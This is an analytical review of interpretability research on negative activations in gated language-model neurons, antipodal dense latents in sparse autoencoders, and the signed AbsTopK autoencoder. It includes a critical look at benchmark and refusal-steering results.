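Clamping 1% of neurons in Llama and Mistral brought their TSE scores close to chance, while clamping 40% or 50% of the other neurons slightly improved them. This perplexity-matched control did much more harm than the 1% clamp on the eight other benchmarks. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a neuroscience term for when damage to one brain area impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to a second area does the reverse.

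The effect on BLiMP is much smaller, at two to five points. Qwen doesn't show the reversal, since clamping its Wasserstein neurons did slightly more harm than the control on the other benchmarks as well as on grammar. The evidence for a special link with grammar therefore comes mainly from two models.

More detailed results from Llama fit the same account. Compared with the perplexity-matched control, the clamp made the model worse at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but no worse at predicting nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Clamping the early layers had the largest effect. Clamping only the first four raised errors on words like "ever" by 20 points.

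In Pythia 1.4B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, the same clamp did more harm to grammar as the Wasserstein neurons' distributions became more unusual. The two controls showed little or no such trend.

### Whether the negative values have a meaning

This clamp acts only on the gate, so it does not test negative activations in general. It removes the contributions of closed gates, which can add or subtract the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ depending on the sign of the linear input. A neuron with an open gate and a negative linear input can still subtract $w_{\text{out}}$ at full strength.

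The generic damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan describe is unlikely to explain the damage to grammar, because the perplexity-matched control blocks the same leak in 20 to 50 times as many neurons and leaves grammar mostly intact.

A harder objection is that zeroing a value removes its average as well as its variation. If a closed gate usually outputs about −0.2, the later layers were trained with that input, and shifting it to 0 could hurt the model's performance even if the exact value carried no information. Kong and colleagues tried four changes to the activation function, but none of them replaces the negative outputs with their average, which would distinguish the effect of losing information from the effect of the shift.

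One of the changes makes a neuron's negative outputs positive without changing their size. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the negative values of 2% of neurons only doubled it in Llama and Mistral. Reversing the sign also did more damage than zeroing the positive values of 2% of neurons. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information.

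That conclusion seems a bit too strong, because reversing an output is a bigger change than removing it. Going from −0.2 to +0.2 is a change of 0.4, while going from −0.2 to 0 is a change of only 0.2. Reversal raised the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 5.9, while removal raised it by about 0.7, a doubling of perplexity. Twice the change therefore increased the loss more than eight times as much. We'd expect four times as much if the increase grew with the square of the change, but errors also compound over dozens of layers. The result shows that the later layers depend heavily on these outputs having the right sign, but not what the sign represents.

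Zeroing the positive values of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity more than zeroing their negative values. Kong and colleagues take this to mean that the positive values carry most of the information.

The closest examination of what the negative values might mean looks at single neurons in Pythia 1.4B. For each neuron, Kong and colleagues collected pairs of tokens whose input vectors were similar but whose pre-activations were far apart. One neuron separated the preposition "for" from the determiner "the". In eight of its ten most separated pairs, both values were negative, but one was much lower than the other. If the two values were −0.75 and −4, for example, GELU would turn them into −0.17 and almost exactly 0, so later layers could still distinguish them. Other neurons separated "and" from various other tokens, or punctuation from words.

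These descriptions cover differences between tokens and don't assign a meaning to negative values. In the "for" and "the" example, both tokens are negative, so a label such as "negative means preposition" would be wrong. The example also shows no sign of opposites, since a preposition isn't the opposite of a determiner. The pattern may be less typical of newer models, since in Llama the most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value.

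There is good evidence that some models need these negative values for grammar, but little evidence that the values have a meaning we can name. Researchers could test this by collecting blind descriptions of ordinary text on which a neuron is negative at a given depth.

Language models can learn grammar without negative neuron values, since models that use ReLU, such as OPT, produce grammatical text. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small gated models from scratch with the gate set to zero whenever its input was negative. These models reached the same loss as ordinary gated models but needed 8.7 billion tokens of text instead of 5.7 billion.

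## Sparse autoencoders that use two latents for one axis

A gated neuron can move the residual stream in either direction along its output vector, but a non-negative SAE needs two latents to do the same. This may be why Sun and colleagues found so many antipodal pairs among latents that are active unusually often.

A latent is dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Roughly 100 of the 16,384 latents in an SAE at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, and some researchers have changed the training loss to get rid of them. The directions that dense latents write could be part of the model or a by-product of training the SAE. The same uncertainty applies to the division of each direction between two latents.

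### The antipodality score

In symbols, the antipodality score of a latent $i$ with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

Suppose an SAE had only three other latents.

| Other latent | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.96 | −0.98 | +0.94 |
| B | −0.90 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.12 |

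The score is 0.94 and comes from latent A. Latent B detects nearly the opposite direction but writes an unrelated one, so it doesn't count as a partner. The two features that Shabalin and Piotrowski count for each gated neuron would score about 0, because their outputs are opposite but their inputs are perpendicular.

The product of two cosines is positive when both are negative or both are positive, so a near-duplicate of latent $i$, with cosines of +0.97 and +0.98, would score 0.95. Sun and colleagues checked and found that scores approach 1 only when both cosines are close to −1. Duplicates add little to an SAE, since one latent could replace both.

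The score rises strongly with how often a latent is active. This trend appears in TopK SAEs for the last layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU SAE for layer 16 of Gemma. The JumpReLU activation function outputs zero unless the pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold.

If a model stored two rare, unrelated features in opposite directions, a sparse autoencoder would also learn an antipodal pair of latents, but each latent would rarely be active. The pairs here are active on a large share of tokens, so they seem more likely to represent a single quantity that varies in both directions.

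*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, also reports that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token. This mostly follows from the geometry. If the encoder directions are exact opposites, the pre-activations are $u + b_1$ and $-u + b_2$, where $u$ is the input's component along the first encoder direction. Both can be positive only if $b_1 + b_2 > 0$. So the two latents can be unable to activate together even if the things they respond to could easily occur together.

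### Removing the dense directions

If SAE training produced dense latents whatever the data, a new SAE would grow new ones after their directions had gone. Sun and colleagues tried this at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

- They trained a TopK SAE and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents.
- They set the model's activations to zero within that subspace and trained a second SAE on what remained.
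- As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

The second SAE had almost no dense latents, while the third had about as many as the first. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either, since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations. SAEs trained separately on different layers provide further evidence. Between layers 10 and 22, their dense latents span largely overlapping subspaces, whereas subspaces spanned by random latents are almost perpendicular from layer to layer.

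A dense latent doesn't necessarily match one quantity in the model. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs that start from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Suppose two quantities $p$ and $q$ both vary on nearly every token. Pairs of opposite latents along $p + q$ and $p - q$ can reconstruct the activations as well as pairs along $p$ and $q$ can. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may be mixtures of this kind. A latent that looks uninterpretable might then be one direction of an axis that the model doesn't use.

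In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained a linear map alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to capture the dense part of the activations. The map passes the activations through a bottleneck of 24 numbers, which can be negative, so one number can cover both ends of an axis. The SAE then needed up to 84% fewer dense latents. Removing what the map had captured raised the model's next-token loss to 7.5 times the original, compared with 2.8 times for removing the 24 directions of greatest variance. The model clearly relies on this part of its activations, but the result doesn't show what any single axis within it represents.

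### A pair linked to the model's confidence

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and most of their explanations rest on correlations or on the weights. In one layer 2 pair, for example, one latent is active on "meaning-heavy" words and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". For two kinds of pair, they also changed the model's activations and measured the effects.

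The first kind involves directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so moving along them hardly changes any token's score directly. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had already linked dense latents to such directions. In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents have more than a fifth of their encoder direction in the ten dimensions that the matrix shrinks most, but these latents make up 40% of the dense ones.

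An ignored direction can still affect the output through RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the unembedding. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4. The total length is 5, so up to a constant factor the useful part shrinks to $3/5 = 0.6$. If the ignored part grows to 6, the useful part shrinks to about 0.45. The scores are then closer together, so the model's prediction is less certain and has higher entropy.

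To test this, Sun and colleagues took one latent from each pair and fixed the residual stream's component along its decoder direction at the value given by the SAE's decoder bias, on 10,000 tokens of web text. Doing this for latent 14325 lowered entropy, and changed it far more than doing the same for 50 random latents. The effect was much smaller when they also kept the RMSNorm divisor at its original value. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its partner, latent 13748, also correlated strongly with entropy. These results fit the mechanism in the example.

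It is less certain that the two latents have opposite effects, because a vector's length doesn't depend on the sign of its components. The table continues the example and shows the size of the useful part after normalisation.

| Usual ignored component | Lowered by 2 | Unchanged | Raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If the component is usually 4, one latent makes the model more certain and the other less certain. If it is usually 0, both make the model less certain, even though they point in opposite directions. Some dense latents are closely aligned with the decoder bias, which suggests that the residual stream often has a large constant component along such directions. But fixing the whole direction removes both latents' contributions at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

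### Pairs whose topics change with the text

In the second kind of pair, the one in the casino and press conference example, each latent seems to track a different topic in each text. Sun and colleagues call these latents context-binding. They stay active over long stretches of tokens, and when the text changes subject, the other latent in the pair often becomes active instead.

Latents 15275 and 11449 in layer 13 are another example. In one text, the first is active on children's mental health and the second on mentions of a podcast. In a text about the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's, the first is active on promotions and the second on financial measures.

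The steering experiment tested whether a latent's direction affects what the model writes next:

- Gemma 2 2B received at least 400 tokens of a text, ending at a line break.
- The researchers collected the phrases of five or more tokens in that text on which each latent was active.
- The model continued the text three times: unsteered, steered towards the first latent, and steered towards the second.
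- A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

To steer the model, they removed the residual stream's component along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. This sets the model's position on the axis regardless of where it was before.

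They counted only the cases where steering changed the judgement, because an unsteered continuation may already resemble one latent's phrases. If steering merely disturbed the text, we'd expect about half of these changes to be in the intended direction. In fact, 81.5% were for the pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for a pair in layer 12. Steering in either direction therefore has a real effect, though it often fails.

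They then gave the judge phrases from other texts on which the same latents had been active. For the 11 pairs that steered best, in layers 12 to 17, between 2% and 5% of judgements were unclear with phrases from the same text (about 4% on average), compared with between 53% and 80% with phrases from other texts (about 69% on average).

The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the latents lack a fixed meaning. A continuation about restaurant promotions has little in common with phrases about children's mental health, but both could be instances of something more general. In the layer 13 pair, the first latent might represent what a text offers its readers and the second the business or programme behind it. This is a guess from two texts, and other contrasts would probably fit them too. Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to explain the latents. Its explanations were specific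 when the examples came from one text ("Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music") and vague when they came from several ("Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts"). The researchers accept that they can't easily rule out an abstract property that is hard to put into words.

A comparison with pairs whose meaning is fixed but abstract, such as past and future, would help interpret the judge's high rate of uncertainty. If the judge were also unsure roughly 70% of the time when given phrases from other texts for those pairs, the high rate would be weak evidence of context-binding.

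If the topics really do change with the text, the two latents are opposites only in the way that "the former" and "the latter" are. What each phrase refers to changes from passage to passage, but within a passage they always refer to different things. Healthcare and a press conference are opposed here only because they are the two subjects the model has to distinguish in this text.

An axis would suit this job because a token attends to earlier tokens according to a dot product, to which one axis could simply contribute $a_{\text{now}} \times a_{\text{then}}$. Suppose the casino passage has $a = +2$ and the passage about the buyer has $a = -2$. For a current token at +2, the axis adds 4 to the attention score for the casino passage and subtracts 4 from the score for the other. Steering the token to −2 swaps these effects. The sign would only mark which earlier passage to draw on, and that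 passage would supply the content. This mechanism is speculative. Sun and colleagues suggest that the latents may work like registers that track the active topic, but they didn't trace a circuit.

### Why one variable gets two latents

The removal experiment concerns the directions themselves. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why an SAE would divide one of them between two latents. The theory covers an idealised SAE that finds the best possible non-negative code, with decoder directions of length one and a penalty on total activation:

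$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2\big] + 2\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i z_i\Big], \qquad z_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dorrell solves the case where $x$ is a single number.

On a line, a decoder direction can only be +1 or −1. Several latents with the same direction do no better than one, because the penalty depends only on the sum of their activations. Activating latents with opposite directions together adds unnecessary penalty. For example, activations of 5 and 2 reconstruct a displacement of 3 with a penalty of 7, while a single activation of 3 has a penalty of 3. The best code therefore needs at most two latents, one for values above the bias $b$ and one for values below it.

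The remaining choice is the bias $b$. If $\lambda$ is small, the reconstruction is nearly exact, and each token adds to the loss in proportion to its distance from $b$. The total distance is smallest when $b$ is the median. The table shows the average distance for three variables that take the values 0, 1 and 2.

| Share of tokens at 0, 1 and 2 | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
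| 60%, 20%, 20% | **0.6** | 0.8 | 1.4 | one latent, pointing up |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 1.0 | **0.6** | 1.0 | two antipodal latents |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 1.4 | 0.8 | **0.6** | one latent, pointing down |

In the first row, more than half of the tokens have the lowest value, so the median is also the lowest value and no tokens lie below it. In the second, the median is in the middle, with tokens on both sides. In the third, the quantity is present on most tokens, but the SAE's only latent for it is active when there is less of it than usual, which could mislead someone interpreting the latent.

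The switch at one half also follows from the size of the reconstruction errors. Suppose a single upward latent encodes a variable that has its lowest value on a share $q$ of tokens. The penalty makes every active value fall short by $\lambda$, because reducing the error any further would cost more than it saved. The best bias makes the errors average zero, so the reconstruction must be too high on the remaining tokens, by an amount $r$:

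$$(1-q)\,\lambda = q\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q} .$$

A downward latent is worth adding if it can correct an error larger than $\lambda$, which is the case when $q < \tfrac{1}{2}$. The error is $2.3\lambda$ when $q = 0.3$, which is large enough to justify the second latent, but only $0.67\lambda$ when $q = 0.6$. These results assume that $\lambda$ is small compared with the gaps between values. The idealised neurons that Dorrell, Latham and Whittington studied switched at 43% for one such variable because their energy penalty is different.

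When there are two latents, their activations are

$$z_+ = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b - \lambda), \qquad z_- = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x - \lambda).$$

The two latents in a pair have opposite encoder directions and opposite decoder directions, so their antipodality score is exactly 1. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute both latents, so the result also applies to a standard SAE with this penalty. The non-negativity constraint alone causes the split, and Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs with signed latents.

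Dorrell tested the solution by optimising ten non-negative units to encode one variable. Only two units were ever active, and their activations matched the formula. In a second simulation, the number of active units changed from one to two at the predicted point. These tests confirm the algebra and show that optimisation can find the solution when the data satisfy the theory's assumptions.

### From one variable to a language model

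The theory puts the bias at the median, so neither latent can be active on more than half of the tokens. Dorrell points out that the dense latents Sun and colleagues studied stay below this limit. But Sun and colleagues also mention earlier SAEs with latents active on more than 50% of tokens, so the limit isn't universal.

The theory alone does not explain the link between density and antipodality. Under the theory, a variable that is at its minimum on 65% of tokens should get a single latent, active on up to 35% of tokens, with no antipodal partner. But most latents that are this active in Gemma have a partner. If the theory applies, the quantities these latents represent must usually vary on both sides of a typical value, and few can be properties that are absent from most text and present in the rest.

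The exact threshold probably doesn't apply to the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied, because TopK limits how many latents are active, not how strongly they activate. If an SAE is penalized only for the number of active latents, the best bias is the most common value instead of the median. For example, if 45% of tokens are at 0, 25% at 1 and 30% at 2, a bias at the median, 1, requires two latents, while a bias at the most common value, 0, requires one. A variable with most of its values near the middle would still be split under either rule.

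Residual streams also have thousands of dimensions. Dorrell shows that with many dimensions and unlimited latents, the best code has one latent for each ray from the bias that contains data. In a test on points arranged in a cross, a dictionary of 30 latents used only four, one for each arm, forming two antipodal pairs. But if two quantities vary at the same time, the points no longer lie on a few rays. A token at $(3, 4)$ has an L1 penalty of 7 with one latent for each axis, but only 5 with a single latent that points straight at it.

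A large enough SAE should therefore replace its antipodal pairs with many specialised latents. Sun and colleagues saw no sign of this in the SAEs they tried. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one antipodal pair reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, and latents aligned with that direction persisted in SAEs with more latents or different sparsity. Even the largest of these SAEs may be far too small, since a few dozen dense quantities can combine in an enormous number of ways.

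## AbsTopK, a sparse autoencoder that allows negative activations

AbsTopK drops the non-negativity constraint, which can make an SAE use two latents for one axis. Zhu and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2026. In their motivating example, "man" is roughly "male" plus "people", and "woman" is roughly "female" plus "people". A non-negative SAE needs three latents for this, while a signed SAE needs two, because one latent can be positive for male and negative for female. Each word activates two latents in either SAE, so the signed SAE needs fewer latents in total but is no sparser.

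Zhu and colleagues also think that splitting axes explains why, in earlier benchmarks, a simple difference of means computed from labelled examples of a concept often steered a model better than SAE latents did.

### The encoder as one step of sparse coding

Sparse coding starts from a fixed set of decoder directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, and looks for the sparse code $z$ that best rebuilds an activation vector $x$:

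$$\min_z\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - (Dz + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

Here $R$ is a penalty that favours sparse codes and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The proximal gradient method solves such problems by repeating two operations. It first moves $z$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, which gives some vector $u$. It then replaces $u$ with the code that best balances closeness to $u$ against the penalty:

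$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - z\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

With step size $\mu$, one round of the method is

$$z_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{prox}_{\mu\lambda R}\big(z + \mu D^{\top}(x - b - Dz)\big).$$

Starting at $z = 0$ and taking a single round with $\mu = 1$ gives

$$z = \mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}\big(D^{\top}x - D^{\top}b\big).$$

This has the form of an SAE encoder, which has a learned matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ in place of $D^{\top}$ and a learned bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ in place of $-D^{\top}b$. The proximal operator is the encoder's activation function, so each activation function corresponds to a penalty.

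| Penalty | Entries allowed to be negative? | What happens to $u$ | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | No | each entry becomes $\max(u_i - \lambda,\, 0)$ | ReLU (shifted) |
| Number of nonzero entries | No | entries below $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ become 0 | JumpReLU |
| At most $k$ nonzero entries | No | the $k$ largest stay, unless negative | TopK |
| At most $k$ nonzero entries | Yes | the $k$ largest in absolute value stay | AbsTopK |

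Keeping an entry at $u_i$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds $u_i^2/2$, so JumpReLU keeps positive entries above the threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The encoder bias can absorb ReLU's shift of $\lambda$.

In the first three rows, non-negativity is a separate condition added to the penalty. Sparsity doesn't require it, since a code with an entry of −3 is as sparse as one with an entry of 3. Removing the condition from the third row gives AbsTopK. Removing it from the first gives a function that shrinks every entry towards zero by $\lambda$, which Wieciech and colleagues use in one of their baselines. Removing it from the second would give a threshold on each side of zero, which Zhu and colleagues left for later work.

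The derivation explains the form of the encoder but doesn't show that the encoder finds good codes. A single step from zero is exact if the decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one, which is impossible when there are more directions than dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tested a signed SAE with five steps instead of one. Its mean squared error on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, fell from 0.179 to 0.148. The single step may therefore limit SAEs at least as much as the ban on negative values.

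### Five pre-activations, and ten

Suppose an SAE has five latents with pre-activations $u = (2.1, -3.0, 0.4, -0.9, 1.2)$, and $k = 2$.

| Function | Resulting code | Squared distance from $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | (2.1, 0, 0, 0, 1.2) | 9.97 |
| AbsTopK | (2.1, −3.0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.41 |

TopK discards the strongest entry because it is negative, and keeps a much weaker one in second place. But this comparison is a little unfair to TopK, because a TopK SAE can learn another latent that points in the opposite direction and has an activation of 3.0 on the same input.

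Giving every latent such a partner makes the two kinds of SAE identical. Take an AbsTopK SAE with $P$ latents, where latent $i$ has encoder direction $w_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. Build a TopK SAE with $2P$ latents by replacing each latent with two:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Encoder bias | Decoder direction | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i^+$ | $w_i$ | $b_i$ | $d_i$ | $u_i$ |
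| $i^-$ | $-w_i$ | $-b_i$ | $-d_i$ | $-u_i$ |

In each pair, one pre-activation is $|u_i|$ and the other is $-|u_i|$, so the $k$ largest of the $2P$ values are the $k$ largest absolute values, as long as $k$ is no larger than $P$. In the example, the ten values are ±2.1, ±3.0, ±0.4, ±0.9 and ±1.2, and TopK keeps 3.0 and 2.1. The 3.0 comes from the second latent's partner, which adds $3.0 \times (-d_2)$, the same vector as the $-3.0 \times d_2$ that AbsTopK adds.

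An AbsTopK SAE is equivalent to a TopK SAE with twice as many latents, arranged in pairs with exactly opposite directions. These pairs are missing from the AbsTopK SAE's list of latents only because each latent represents both members of a pair.

Two untied latents on an axis can both have negative biases, which leaves a range of inputs in the middle where neither is active. In a tied pair, one bias is the negative of the other, so one of the two latents always has a positive pre-activation (unless both are exactly zero) and is inactive only if it is not among the $k$ selected. This is a disadvantage for features that have no opposite. In an ordinary TopK SAE, a latent for Hebrew text can harmlessly have a pre-activation of −4 on a French sentence. In AbsTopK, the −4 would probably be selected and subtract the Hebrew direction from the reconstruction. Training therefore has to keep the latent's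 pre-activation close to zero on all irrelevant text, rather than just low as in TopK.

### Which width is a fair comparison

At equal width, AbsTopK and TopK have the same number of parameters, but AbsTopK can use twice as many directions. Nelson and colleagues say that allowing negative values "effectively doubles the capacity of the dictionary", meaning the set of decoder directions. The code also carries more information, because specifying one of $P$ latents and its sign takes as many bits as specifying one of $2P$ latents.

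A TopK SAE of width $2P$ has as many directions as an AbsTopK SAE of width $P$, but twice the parameters. It can copy any such AbsTopK SAE exactly, so with perfect training its reconstruction error would never be higher. Matching that error with half the parameters would be a success for AbsTopK. If AbsTopK did much worse, the requirement that its directions come in opposite pairs would be increasing its error.

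The first comparison shows what an SAE can achieve with a given number of parameters, and the second shows whether signed axes are a good use of them. Zhu and colleagues ran only the first, with all their SAEs 16 times as wide as the activations. When Wieciech and colleagues tested how well their signed SAE recovered known axes, they allowed for the difference by letting a non-negative SAE use two latents per axis.

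### Reconstruction and benchmark tasks

Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on activations from the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, using about 120 million tokens of text per SAE. They set $k$ to about a tenth of the number of dimensions in the model's activations, or 230 active latents per token in Gemma. In most settings, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error and did the least damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

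They then compared the SAEs on six tasks from SAEBench, a public benchmark, at two layers of each model. The table summarises the eight comparisons for each task. The best possible score on each task is 1.

| Task | What the SAE has to do | AbsTopK best of the three | Average lead over TopK | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | remove hazardous biology knowledge and keep other knowledge | 6 of 8 | +0.03 | −0.06 to +0.07 |
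| Absorption | keep a first-letter latent active on every word with that letter | 6 of 8 | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.07 |
| Spurious correlation removal | remove gender from a biased classifier of professions | 8 of 8 | +0.06 | +0.04 to +0.09 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | disrupt the detection of one class and no other | 8 of 8 | +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| RAVEL | change one fact about an entity and leave the rest | 6 of 8 | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.09 |
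| Sparse probing | classify text from a few latents | 6 of 8 | +0.02 | −0.04 to +0.06 |

AbsTopK has the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and the lowest, without a tie, in five. Most of its leads are small, and the results have no error bars. The results are also unsteady. On unlearning in GPT-2 small, for example, AbsTopK trails TopK by 0.06 at layer 6 but leads by 0.04 at layer 8.

The two tasks on which AbsTopK always scores best both measure what happens when researchers set selected latents to zero. Zhu and colleagues treat the first as a test of steering in both directions, but zeroing a latent doesn't steer in either direction. A simpler explanation for AbsTopK's lead may be that zeroing one signed latent has the same effect as zeroing both latents in a tied pair. If researchers can zero ten latents in each SAE, they can remove ten whole axes from AbsTopK, but only five from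 a TopK SAE that splits each of those axes into two latents.

### A second group gets different results

Nelson and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK again, using the same training recipe for both. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. They tested the SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and on artificial data.

| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
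| Error, Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Error, DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Error, artificial data | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Spurious correlation removal, Pythia-160M | 0.381 | 0.330 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, Pythia-160M | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, Pythia-160M | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Similarity of directions between training runs, Pythia-160M | 0.813 | 0.873 |

AbsTopK's reconstructions were about 7% and 8% worse on the two real models, and it also did worse on the two tasks where Zhu and colleagues had found its most consistent lead. Nelson and colleagues suspect that differences in training procedure explain the conflicting reconstruction results. They also point out that zeroing a latent may suit TopK better, because a value of zero in TopK clearly means that a concept is absent. This argument points in the opposite direction from the one about removing whole axes, and it isn't clear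 which effect is larger.

Nelson and colleagues built the artificial data from 4,096 random directions, with coefficients equally likely to be positive or negative. A TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents to cover both signs of every direction, but it had only 4,096, which helps explain why AbsTopK did better on these data. If real activations were similar, AbsTopK should have done better on them too. It did worse, which suggests that models use most directions mainly in one sign, although the real and artificial data also differ in other ways.

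AbsTopK does have one advantage in both real models, because SAEs that start from different random seeds learn more similar directions. In Pythia-160M, the sets of latents active for a given token also overlap much more, at 0.63 compared with 0.40 for TopK, where overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. This consistency is a good reason to consider signed latents, whether or not their two sides have opposite meanings.

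### Steering towards refusal

Zhu and colleagues also steered models to make them safer and measured how this affected their general ability. They tested safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A higher HarmBench score here means safer behaviour.

| Model and layer | Test | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
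|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
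| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK's clearest advantage is on MMLU in Gemma, where steering with it lowered the score by 0.9 and 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 and 3.7 for TopK. On HarmBench, it beat the better of the other two SAEs by 0.4 to 2.2 points. For scale, a score of 80% on 400 independent prompts has a standard error of 2 points.

Zhu and colleagues say that AbsTopK matches or even surpasses difference in means. "Matches" seems more accurate, because AbsTopK scored up to one point lower on HarmBench in three of the four settings and never led by more than 0.3 on MMLU.

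These results are also only weakly connected to negative activations. The experiment steers each model only towards safer behaviour. A non-negative SAE can steer in both directions too, because the constraint applies to the encoder's output, not to the value a researcher sets when steering. In the toy network that Bal audited, subtracting a non-negative latent's direction worked very well. Zhu and colleagues would need further evidence to show that AbsTopK steers better because its latents are signed.

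According to a third-party summary, the ICLR version adds two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the HarmBench score rose from 15.2 to 91.3 with AbsTopK, 89.2 with TopK, 89.9 with JumpReLU and 92.4 with difference in means, much the same pattern as before. The figures for Qwen (layer 18) and for MMLU in Gemma (layer 12) are unchanged from the October version.

### The man/woman latent

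The main example of opposite meanings is the man/woman latent. In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues identify it as latent 15741 and show its activations on three pairs of sentences, such as "In the bustling market, a man stood by the flower stall" and the same sentence with "woman" in place of "man".

One of the sentences has a man who "remained calm and focused on her work", apparently because someone wrote it about a woman and then swapped the noun. The slip doesn't affect the measurement, because these language models process text from left to right and "her" comes after "man". Everything before the noun is the same in both versions, so the change of sign must come from the noun, and matched pairs are a good design for the narrow purpose of showing this.

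They are much weaker evidence of a gender axis, since a search through so many latents could turn up a similar example for almost any two words. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has $16 \times 2{,}304 = 36{,}864$ latents. If the 230 latents active on one word had nothing to do with the 230 active on another, the expected number active on both would be

$$\frac{230^2}{36{,}864} \approx 1.4 ,$$

and about half of those, or 0.7, would have opposite signs. Latents that are active unusually often push this number up. Looking for a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "Tuesday" could well succeed too. Three sentences are better than one, but they all test the same two nouns.

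Gendered words that weren't used to find the latent, such as "uncle" and "aunt", would test it better. To learn whether positive and negative activations of a latent generally have opposite meanings, researchers would have to sample latents at random instead of searching for good examples.

### Sorting latents with a language model

According to the third-party summary, the conference version partly addresses this. Zhu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort latents from Gemma 2 2B by whether each side had a clear meaning and whether the two meanings were opposites.

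| Judgement | AbsTopK, layer 12 | TopK, layer 12 | AbsTopK, layer 16 | TopK, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides clear, and opposite | 20.2% | 2.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| Both sides clear, not opposite | 9.5% | 2.7% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| One side clear | 56.4% | 78.8% | 57.8% | 80.3% |
| Neither side clear | 13.9% | 15.9% | 11.0% | 15.6% |

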